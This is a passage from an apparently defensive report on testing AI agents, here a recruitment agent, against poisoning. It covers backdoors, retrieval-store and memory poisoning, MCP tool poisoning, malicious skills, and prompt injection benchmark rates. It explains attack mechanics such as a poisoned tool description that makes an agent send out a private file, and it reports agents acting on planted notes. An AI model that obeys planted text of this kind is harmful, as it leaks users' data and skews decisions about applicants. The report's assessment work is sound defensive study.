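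A backdoor that has mostly faded can still be useful to an attacker. If it works 7% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can present the trigger 20 times has a 77% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Getting poison into a training set

All of these experiments began with the poison already in the data. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely a stranger's text is to get into training data through a web page's comment section. They found comments on 3.4% of a large sample of pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the page's text, and 5.5% of those also passed the filters that one open training dataset uses. Multiplying the three rates gives a likelihood of about 0.13%.

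At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the dataset has to try to post on about 190,000 pages, which might be possible with automation. The estimate doesn't account for spam protection on real websites, since the researchers posted nothing on the live web. Combining their rate with the 250-document result is also risky, because their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents behind that result averaged 1,680 tokens.

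### Testing a model for backdoors

Standard benchmarks do little to reveal poisoning. Among Hu and colleagues' largest models, the poisoned versions averaged 58.5% on general tests and the clean one 58.3%. Reading the agent's answers does not help much either. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their poisoned agents, at the standard setting, never mentioned the theft in their replies, so the assessor has to examine the tool calls.

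An employer that fine-tunes a model on its own records can inspect the examples and find out who supplied them. It should count the examples from each outside source rather than rely on percentages. A contractor's 100 examples are only 0.1% of a set of 100,000, but the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor needed fewer than 100. The employer cannot inspect pretraining data this way, so it has to ask the developer which sources the developer used and how it treated text that anyone could post.

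Tests of the finished model should use realistic material, because the trigger may be something ordinary. For the recruitment agent, they should include real job titles, employers and universities. They should also vary the system date, since a backdoor set to activate next year will not appear in tests that use this year's date.

Testers can also increase how randomly the model chooses its words, which can make a backdoor activate without its trigger. At one such setting, a poisoned model in the *SilentCall* experiments made the malicious call in about 1.3% of ordinary conversations. At that rate, 300 independent test conversations would have about a 98% chance of exposing the backdoor. A variant trained to hide the backdoor better made the call about half as often, and other backdoors may never activate without their triggers. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model from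 an unknown publisher is safe.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of poisoning outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of at least 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin propaganda. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers excluded the network from their training data. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the sites seemed designed to influence chatbots more than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). This tactic is known as "LLM grooming".

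A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested 10 chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims and reported that the chatbots repeated them in a third of their answers. Many people took this as proof of poisoned training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, for example, describes the network's articles as entering the training data of major chatbots. But a NewsGuard passage in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", which could mean web pages that a chatbot finds while answering.

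*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit from April 2025, reached a very different figure. Its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeated them from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Of the 34 answers that cited one, 14 came from NewsGuard's own prompts and 20 from prompts about very specific stories on Pravda sites. Prompts about broad claims that reputable media had already debunked led to no Pravda citations. The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search finds little except propaganda. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation.

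The audit was small, and its researchers call it preliminary. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) covered much more, with 6,000 questions, five models and nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with it, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news sources far more often.

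Results still vary with the subject. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a different, EU-sanctioned Russian outlet. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Demos pointed to false material planted on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find when they search.

The two explanations overlap, because propagandists can seek out data voids and fill them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes grooming this way. On the evidence so far, NewsGuard's 33% figure is a poor guide to what people see when they ask ordinary questions about the war. It may be more relevant to an AI agent that researches obscure subjects. Little is written online about most job applicants, so if a recruitment agent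 searches the web for an applicant's name, a single malicious page could be most of what it finds.

None of this shows that the network has changed what models learn in training. The April 2025 audit used the chatbots' ordinary web versions, which can search, so its low figures do not rule out an effect on training either. The network's 3.6 million articles are not comparable to the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study, which planted a backdoor with a rare trigger. Propaganda about Ukraine is meant to cause a general shift in what a model says, and it has to compete with much other text on the subject.

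An assessor can often tell the two routes apart by asking the same questions with web search on and then off. A claim that first appeared after the model's training ended must have come from retrieval or from the question itself. If a false claim disappears when search is off, the employer can block the websites that supplied it. If it remains, the employer probably needs a different model or a correction from the developer.

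## Checking retrieval stores, memories and tool descriptions

If an agent finds a false claim on the open web, blocking the website deals with it. The same claim is harder to spot in the employer's own files, which recruiters expect to be reliable. Without retraining the model, an attacker can plant a text once in a retrieval store, the agent's memory or a tool description, and the agent may then read it in hundreds of later tasks.

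### How a planted passage changes an answer

A retrieval store can hold millions of passages, far more than fit in the context, so the software has to choose among them. A program called a retriever converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then scores each passage T against the question Q:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), f(T))

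Here f is the conversion and Sim measures how close the two lists are. The software copies the highest-scoring passages (five in many experiments) into the context.

According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a planted passage must meet two conditions. The retriever must select it for the attacker's target question, and it must then make the model give the attacker's answer. The paper reports that an earlier attack (Zhong and others, 2023) met only the first condition, because retrievers selected its strings of random characters but these could not make the model give a chosen answer. The two conditions can also conflict. A passage that only repeats the question scores very highly with the retriever but supports no answer, while a persuasive lie may rank below genuine passages whose wording is closer to the question.

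Zou and colleagues tested 100 factual questions on each of three large public stores and planted five passages for each question. Their attacker could not read the store or send queries to the model or the retriever. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded for 91% to 99% of the questions. When the researchers planted only the question itself, the retriever always selected it, but the model gave the attacker's answer in 2% to 6% of cases.

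The attack was easier because the attacker had planted five passages, as many as the retriever selected. In the smallest store, about 96% of what the model received therefore came from the attacker, leaving almost no genuine text for comparison. But the attacker did not always need to tune the wording for the retriever. Plausible false passages, with nothing added to make the retriever select them, succeeded for 57%, 69% and 100% of questions in the three stores.

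*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed the attacker only one document per question. Each document presented the false answer as a recent correction of the accepted one. The study used questions from the same three datasets, but with much smaller stores.

| Study | Dataset | Genuine passages in the store | Planted per question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 5 | 97% |
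| Zou and colleagues | HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 5 | 99% |
| Zou and colleagues | MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 5 | 91% |
| Lu and colleagues | Natural Questions | 115–127 | 1 | 86–91% |
| Lu and colleagues | HotpotQA | 200 | 1 | 74–80% |
| Lu and colleagues | MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 1 | 61–63% |

The *ToxicRAG* results need some care. All 100 planted documents went into the same store, so they made up almost half of the Natural Questions store and a third of the HotpotQA one. They made up about 1% of the MS-MARCO store, where success was lowest. The four models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. Still, the wording of the planted documents mattered. When Lu and colleagues limited the *PoisonedRAG* attack to one document per question, it succeeded only 22% to 46% of the time.

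An applicant for a supervisor's post can easily guess that the recruitment agent will look up what happened to earlier applicants with similar experience. One old CV gives that applicant one passage in the store, and applications under several names would give them more. The employer may have only a few hundred files on past supervisors, which would make its store more like the small ones than the ones with millions of passages.

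Planted passages can also work like a backdoor. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval, describes passages that the retriever selects only when a question contains a trigger. Most published versions of this attack assume that the attacker knows the inner workings of the retriever and the model, which few applicants would. Another attack trains the retriever itself to select the attacker's passages, so an employer that downloads a retriever from an unknown publisher should be as cautious as it would be with a language model.

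### How a false note outlasts the document it came from

One hostile document can leave a false note in an agent's memory that affects later sessions. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured whether the system saves the note, whether it retrieves the note in a later session, and whether the agent then acts on it. They planted text in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, and tested six models.

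Some of the notes were meant to change the agent's actions, such as how it handled files. Models that controlled their own memory saved these notes in between 6.5% (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 97% (OpenAI's GPT-5.4) of attempts. When a later request was on the same subject as the note, the software retrieved the note in 94% to 98% of cases. Once the note was retrieved, the agent acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. This last range is the paper's headline figure, but it covers only sessions in which the note was already in the context. Across all three stages (saving, retrieval and action), the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases when the later request was related to the note, and in 5% or fewer when it was not.

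Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well almost entirely because of the first stage, where it rarely saved a false note about actions. It still acted on 60% of such notes that reached its context. If an employer switches to a more cautious model but keeps the old memory, the new model may therefore act on false notes already stored there.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the live versions of ChatGPT and Claude. On each product, 24 of the 25 planted the note. They chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so this shows that the method works on real products but not how often it would succeed.

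Like a document, an email can plant a false note in an agent's memory. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, a personal agent that can check its user's inbox on a schedule. They counted an attack as successful only if a single email planted the note, the agent's visible answer did not reveal it, and the note changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. With GPT-5.4 as the model, attacks succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases during scheduled checks and in 75% when the user had asked about the inbox. These rates are probably higher than they would be for false notes in general, because the researchers had discarded notes that did not change the agent's behaviour when inserted directly.

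Their successful emails came from a language model they had trained for the purpose. Five kinds of simple, handwritten attack never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an assessor who tried only these would have given both models a perfect score.

Asking the agent what it has done helps only if somebody acts on the answer. When the user's request included an instruction to report every action, the rate of fully successful attacks on OpenClaw fell from 75% to 1.8%, because the agent's answers revealed the attack. The agent still saved the false note in 67.9% of cases, and the note still changed later behaviour in 48.2%. A recruiter is therefore protected only if they notice the note in the report and delete it.

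The memory software, as well as the model, affects whether a planted text influences later sessions. *MemoryDojo* compared five memory systems using the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with one text planted in the first session. The text affected at least one later session in 14.5% of runs with the most resistant system and 45.7% with the least. Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, so most of the difference arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, retrieved the planted content in only a third of later sessions because its search returns short facts and can leave out the rest of a stored record.

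A memory that already held about 50 ordinary conversations was harder to exploit, and the planted text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. But because an agent does many tasks, 45% of runs with one system still included at least one affected task. Testing an agent with an empty memory would miss this difference.

Companies already try to plant notes of this kind. Microsoft (2026) found that "Summarize with AI" buttons on some websites contained hidden instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. It counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but this count of attempts does not establish how many assistants saved the note. The button's link fills in the user's request with this text, so the agent receives the company's words as if the user had typed them. A CV-writing service could put the same button on its clients' online profiles.

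In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint published a threat model in which an agent saves hidden text from a web page to its memory as a lasting "fact". According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the agent may trust this fact weeks later in unrelated tasks. The results from Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that related tasks are the much greater danger. The planted text may not need to contain an instruction. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026) studies attackers who leave credible misinformation where OpenClaw is likely to come across it during its scheduled activity.

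### Tool descriptions and downloadable skills

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting to tool servers, the programs that supply tools. The server also supplies the tools' descriptions, so anyone who writes a description can put text into the agent's context. *MCP Tool Poisoning Attacks* (pratikdhanave, 2025) points out that the user often cannot see this text.

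The security company Invariant Labs named the resulting attack "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). Willison explains it with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description contains an instruction for the agent to read a private file and pass its contents to the tool in an extra field. The tool sends the file to the attacker and returns the correct sum, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

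A poisoned description can also affect tools from other suppliers. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) demonstrated this with an agent connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and an untrusted one. The untrusted server made the agent send out the user's message history through the genuine WhatsApp tool. Encryption did not prevent the theft because it protects messages only as they travel between devices, and the agent works with the readable text.

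According to a summary by pratikdhanave (2025), the demonstration in *WhatsApp MCP exploited* had two versions. One used a "sleeper" server, which seems harmless when the user connects it. The other was an indirect prompt injection that needed only an ordinary WhatsApp message to the user, with no malicious server. Invariant Labs showed that the attacks were possible but reported no real victims. It also offered a scanner for tool servers, so it had an interest in publicising the danger.

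Approving a tool once is not enough, since its supplier can change the description afterwards. Asking the user to confirm each call may not help either. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that a server can attack as soon as the agent connects to it, before anyone uses its tools. If the recruitment agent has a calendar tool for booking interviews, the supplier's text is in the agent's context while it reads CVs and sends emails. The employer should assess the tools together and disconnect any that the task does not need.

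Skills raise a similar problem. A skill is a downloadable package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to carry out a particular kind of task. An agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so an attacker who publishes one does not have to disguise a command as data. An employer that installs a "CV screening" skill lets the skill's publisher influence how the agent judges applicants.

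Attackers already use downloadable software in this way. *MemoryDojo* cites a May 2026 report by the security company Socket on TrapDoor, a campaign that spread a program for stealing cryptocurrency through 34 software packages. These were ordinary code packages, but anyone who installs a skill has to trust a stranger's work in much the same way.

### Inspecting the recruitment agent

An assessor can put the same four questions to each place where planted text might persist.

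| Question | Store of past hiring decisions | Agent memory | Tool descriptions and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it? | Recruiters, managers and past applicants whose words are in the files | The agent, and through it anyone whose text it reads | Suppliers and publishers, at installation and at every update |
| What should each entry record? | Who wrote the original text, and when it entered the store | The session that produced the note, its date, and every outside text then in the context | Publisher, version, approval date and a copy of the approved text |
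| Which decisions did it touch? | Rankings made with the passage in the context | Rankings made with the note, or a later note based on it, in the context | Any ranking made while that version was connected |
| What remains after deletion? | Copies in the search index and backups, and notes based on the passage | Later notes that repeat the content | Notes and files that the agent created under its influence |

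A list of staff with access to the store doesn't show everyone who can write to it, because recruiters copy applicants' words into it. To test this route, the assessor can put a harmless, unusual statement in a test CV, such as that the applicant keeps bees. After the agent has processed the CV and the session has ended, the assessor searches the store and the memory for any mention of beekeeping, including paraphrases, since memory systems often reword what they save. The assessor then starts a new session, asks about the applicant's interests and checks whether the statement comes back. It is best to run the test on a copy of the real memory, which is already full of other notes.

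Each note in the agent's memory should have a recorded source and date. The label "written by the agent" is of little use if the agent had 30 CVs in its context at the time, so the record should list all 30. Current memory systems lack a robust way to track sources, so the employer may have to ask its supplier to add one. Tool descriptions are easier to check because ordinary code can compare each one with the approved copy whenever the agent starts, and disconnect the tool if anything has changed.

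**Tracing decisions.** Suppose that on 20 May a recruiter finds a note in the agent's memory stating that supervisors need a certificate from a particular training company. The employer has no such rule. The note's record shows that the agent wrote it on 3 March while processing a cover letter, and the logs show that it was in the context for 14 rankings. During two of those sessions the agent wrote new notes repeating the requirement, and these were in the context for another six rankings, so the employer now has 20 to review.

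It can repeat each one in a separate copy of the system, with and without the false notes. It should run each version several times because a model's output varies between runs. Applicants who reach the shortlist only when the notes are absent probably lost an interview because of them. If the employer had not logged which notes the agent retrieved, it would have to treat every ranking between 3 March and 20 May as suspect.

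Sometimes the investigation starts from a strange decision, with no known poisoned entry. Lu and colleagues mention two research tools for tracing a poisoned answer back to its source, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, but did not test either. These may help find the first bad entry, but the employer still needs its logs to find the other people affected.

**Deletion.** Deleting the original note would not have been enough in this example, and the experiments suggest this is common. In *MemoryDojo*, the agents' own later notes supplied some or all of the planted content in 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved it. When the researchers refined the planted text to suit each memory system, the range rose to between 37% and 63%. Deleted documents can also reappear. Tran and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Copilot for Microsoft 365 revealed content from a confidential document that had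 supposedly been deleted.

The employer could restore the memory as it stood on 2 March, which would remove the false note and everything based on it, but also 11 weeks of legitimate notes. The employer may therefore prefer to delete the false notes individually and then repeat the search for paraphrases. In either case, it should first save a restricted-access copy of the memory and the logs, because a rejected applicant may need them as evidence. Neither option changes the 20 rankings, which remain as they are until someone corrects them.

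## Testing how often an agent can be hijacked

Listing where outside text can enter an agent shows which attacks are possible, but not how often they would work. The usual measure of that is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions. The rate can vary widely with those conditions. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5% in one test by the security company Gray Swan and 4.7% in another.

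### Designing the test

An employer testing its recruitment agent should start with tasks from the agent's real work and documents of realistic length. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long research papers, CVs, code and emails, because most earlier benchmarks used inputs of a few hundred tokens at most. MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had stopped almost every attack on the earlier benchmarks, but when a request for a high score was hidden in long papers, one simple attack succeeded every time.

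The test environment should also be realistic, where that is safe. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) ran the personal agent OpenClaw on a real machine, with working test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the 169 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks posted in a group chat worked every time against all five models, which a test limited to emails and web pages would have missed.

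The assessor then lists what the attacker can write and know. An applicant controls their own CV, cover letter and emails, and can guess that an agent ranks the applications, but cannot see the recruiter's request or the other CVs. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) sets similar limits. Its attackers are ordinary participants, such as a buyer or a supplier, who do not know the user's exact request and can write only where someone in that role normally could. Testers who know more can still find useful weaknesses, but the assessor should report their results as closer to a worst case.

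A test should judge an attack's success by what the agent does, because a model may quote a planted instruction, or warn the user about it, without following it. For the recruitment agent, an attack might count as successful if the agent puts a test applicant in the top five when the same CV without the hidden text comes eighth. Ordinary code can check this in the saved ranking. Zhao and colleagues similarly looked for sent emails, transactions and changed security settings. They also required evidence that the planted text had influenced the agent, so that they didn't count unrelated mistakes as successful attacks.

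Code cannot easily check whether a summary is misleading, so testers often use a language model as a judge, which also needs testing. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared its judges with human reviewers on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single model scored 0.53 and tended to miss successful attacks, while a panel of three models from different companies scored 0.92.

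Every attacked task also needs a clean run, in which the agent does the same work without the planted text. In Liu and colleagues' CV tests, one small model gave the result the attacker wanted in 5% of clean runs and at least 93% of attacked ones, so the attack clearly caused the increase. An employer's own results may be less clear. If the agent shortlists a test CV in 40% of clean runs and 45% of attacked ones, it would have shortlisted the CV in most of those 45% without the attack.

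Comparing attacked runs with clean runs can also reveal harm from attacks that fail. In the INFUSE tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted text in only 8.4% of attacked runs, but it completed 52.6% of its tasks under attack, compared with 75% in clean runs. The clean figure comes from only 40 runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. An attack that stops an agent from finishing reading an applicant's file harms the applicant even if the attacker gains nothing.

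Finally, the testers should try again after seeing the results, as a determined attacker would, because a rate based only on first tries mostly measures how good the testers' first ideas were.

### Who should do the attacking

An employer can cheaply rerun a fixed set of attacks after every update to see whether the agent has become easier to hijack. But the set goes out of date as attackers invent new methods, and developers may train their models on public attacks. Zhao and colleagues note that Gray Swan keeps most of an earlier benchmark private to reduce this problem.

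Public sets can also mislead because of how their attacks were chosen. After its public competition, Gray Swan published 95 attacks that had worked against Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but not against any closed commercial model in its tests. This was a sensible precaution against misuse. But an employer that ran those attacks against one of the same closed models would get a success rate near zero because Gray Swan had left out every attack that worked on it.

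Automated attackers are programs that write an attack, observe the agent's response and revise it. They can make thousands of attempts at every entry point. Some need access to the model's internal calculations, which an employer does not have if it rents a commercial model. Others use a second language model to write the attacks. A low hijacking rate may mean only that the automated attacker was weak, so the assessor should first check that the attacker can hijack an agent with known weaknesses.

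People are better at noticing what a particular agent is for and which false story would fit. But they are expensive, and their results are hard to repeat because so much depends on who takes part. An employer could reasonably use people to find new attacks, software to vary them, and a private, fixed set of the successful ones for later checks.

### The Gray Swan competition

The Gray Swan competition is the best public evidence on what human attackers can do. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for work such as shopping or email, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

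Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, for an overall rate of about 3.2%. But participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. Dividing by submissions instead gives 12.8%. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who sees only "the success rate" cannot tell which one it is.

The rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite Opus 4.5's low rate, participants successfully attacked it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. They successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Tool-using agents, which include the recruitment agent, had the highest overall rate, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding.

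Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on a strong model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen succeeded against Opus 4.5. An employer that collects attacks using a free, weaker model may therefore badly underestimate the risk to a stronger one.

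Some attacks also worked across very different tasks. One group of 63 nearly identical texts, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Many employers may rent the same model, so an applicant who finds such a text could use it on all of those employers.

Buying a more capable model does not reliably protect against hijacking. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded against each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, which means that more capable models tended to be slightly harder to hijack, but with so few models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi.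 Nguyen and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation, −0.28, using a different test of capability. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are.

The competition's figures have several limits. Participants knew more than a real attacker would, as in the scenario with the deadline email. The organisers also asked suppliers to turn off their extra filters, and they disabled most models' step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning helped a little in the one comparison they made, where 30% of the rerun attacks worked on Kimi K2 with it and 35% without it.

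Other conditions made the attacker's job harder. Each attack had to work in a single turn, so the attacker couldn't build on the agent's reply, and in nearly all scenarios it also had to leave no sign in the agent's visible answer. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because real attackers would know less, but that seems too strong. The average includes failed attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more than 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5.

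The competition ran each attempt only once, although repeating an attack did not always give the same result, even on the same model. Several companies whose models were tested also helped design the scenarios, and Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition. The models' names were hidden from participants, which reduces the concern about bias but does not remove it.

### Longer tasks and false claims

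INFUSE, from October 2026, tests agents that work through a computer's command line on 40 longer tasks, such as repairing software or organising files. Nguyen and colleagues planted attacks in places the agent would encounter while working, including file names and the output of other programs. They tested 19 models in 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 of them without added defences. In the undefended runs, the attacks' average success rate was 19.6% when scored by the judge model and 15.4% when checked by ordinary code.

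The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because many of the model's runs reached a spending limit and stopped early. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the result as resistance to attack. The code checks gave the same model a rate of 11.4%. An assessor should find out how many runs finished before trusting a low rate.

The software around the model also had a large effect. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models and tasks, only 102 worked again. Part of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs, which the competition also found. Even so, an employer cannot assume that a rate measured on a bare model applies to its own agent.

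Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark appeared in November 2026, study "task tampering", in which an attack leaves the user's task in place but corrupts its result. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the order record, which authorises $899.99. In the evidence, the buyer claims the refund should be $1,074.99. If the agent accepts the buyer's figure, it still settles the dispute with the right tool but enters the wrong amount.

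The buyer can get the larger sum by commanding the agent to pay it, or by making a false statement, for example that company policy adds repair costs to refunds or that the system cannot process a smaller amount. For each of 90 cases, Zhang and colleagues wrote up to six kinds of attack aimed at the same harmful result, and tested them on five models. Without a defence, the average success rate was 17%. Commands succeeded 15% of the time, false rules 21.2%, and false claims about the current situation 18.6%.

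A filter that removes suspicious text widened the gap between commands and false claims. It cut the success rate of commands to 2.4%, but false claims still worked 12.1% of the time. Testing only commands would make such a filter look much more effective than it is.

Zhang and colleagues count planted text as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make, so not every false statement is an injection. An applicant who exaggerates their own experience is lying about a subject that a CV is supposed to cover, and the employer needs references to find that out. It is an injection, however, if the applicant writes that the employer has waived its certificate requirement, because only the employer can decide that. The assessor's test CVs should include statements of this second kind.

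In all 90 cases, the user's request made clear how to settle the disputed point. Recruiters' requests are unlikely to be this clear, so a real agent may have less information to help it reject a false claim.

### Why rates from different tests do not compare

| Test | The attacks | What counts as success | Range across models, without added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Written by people who see the conversation and can keep trying | The harmful action, usually with no sign of it in the visible answer | 0.5–8.5% |
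| Nguyen and colleagues | Prepared in advance and placed in files or program output | A judge model decides that the planted text influenced the agent's actions or decisions | 3.2–41.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prepared in advance, without knowledge of the exact request | A particular wrong value or action | 11.1–23.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Prepared in advance and sent through live channels | The attacker's goal, confirmed where possible from its effects | 10.7–29.6% |

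Several models appear in more than one test. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 1% of the time in the competition and 11.1% in the task-tampering benchmark, and attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 1.3% of the time in the competition and 8.4% in INFUSE. The competition counted every failed experiment as an attempt and usually required concealment, whereas the benchmarks used finished attacks, so the gap does not show that prepared attacks are several times more dangerous than human attackers.

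The two rates for Opus 4.5 probably also differ because of how the attacks were selected. The 4.7% comes from a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. An employer choosing between two models should compare them on the same test, preferably inside its own agent.

### Figures for newer models

Newer models have replaced those in the competition. Developers publish test results for new models in system cards, the documents that describe a model at release. Claude Opus 5's results were much better than Opus 4.5's. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2%, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

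Later cards show the same trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some situations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer version in November, so these cards are already a little out of date. An assessor needs the card for the exact model the agent uses.

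A system card cannot replace a test of the agent itself, because Anthropic has an interest in good results and its tests do not include an employer's tools or documents. Results for one model can also differ widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards.

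Even if a test records no successful hijackings, some uncertainty remains about the true rate. If that rate were 2.3%, a tester running 129 independent trials would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no successes. With only 20 trials, the chance would be about the same if the true rate were 14%.

### What repetition does to a low rate

Attackers can often try more than once, and many different people may attack the same agent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one success is:

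P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications a year and 100 of them (1%) contain hidden instructions. At the competition's lowest success rate, p = 0.5%, the chance that at least one of these attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 1,000 attempts, it is about 99%.

The formula assumes attempts are independent, but measured results show they are not. The table gives the formula's results for the single-attempt rates of two models.

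| Model and setting | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark (4.7% on one attempt) | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no extra safeguards (17.8% on one attempt) | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attacker can always hijack one task in a set of 20 and can never hijack the other 19. The average success rate on a single attempt is 5%. After 100 attempts at each task, the attacker has still hijacked only one, while the formula would predict success on nearly all 20. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and one in which every task is equally easy to hijack.

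Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts, and the success rate could rise suddenly once a successful text circulates among applicants. The employer may learn too, and block a sender after the first suspicious CV. The formula is therefore a rough guide to how quickly a small risk grows, and an assessor with enough time should directly measure success after 10 and 100 attempts.

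The expected number of successful attacks is n × p, where n is the number of attempts and p is their average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. At a rate of 0.5%, an employer should expect about five successes in every 1,000 attempts. Each could deprive another applicant of an interview, so for the people affected, the expected number may matter more than the chance of at least one success.

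### Why these tests miss backdoors

Testers supply the attack in a prompt injection test, but to test for a backdoor in the same way, they would need to know its trigger. If the test material doesn't contain the trigger and the backdoor never activates without it, p is zero in every trial. The formula then gives zero for any number of trials, so running more of them would not help detect the backdoor.

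Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and trying one per second would take about 79 years. The realistic test material suggested earlier may contain a trigger that applicants would supply by accident, but it will not reveal a secret phrase. A low attack success rate therefore does not show whether the model has a backdoor.

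## Assessing discrimination, with automated hiring as the worked case

A recruitment agent's attack success rate would be the same whether the harm fell on all kinds of applicants or almost entirely on women.

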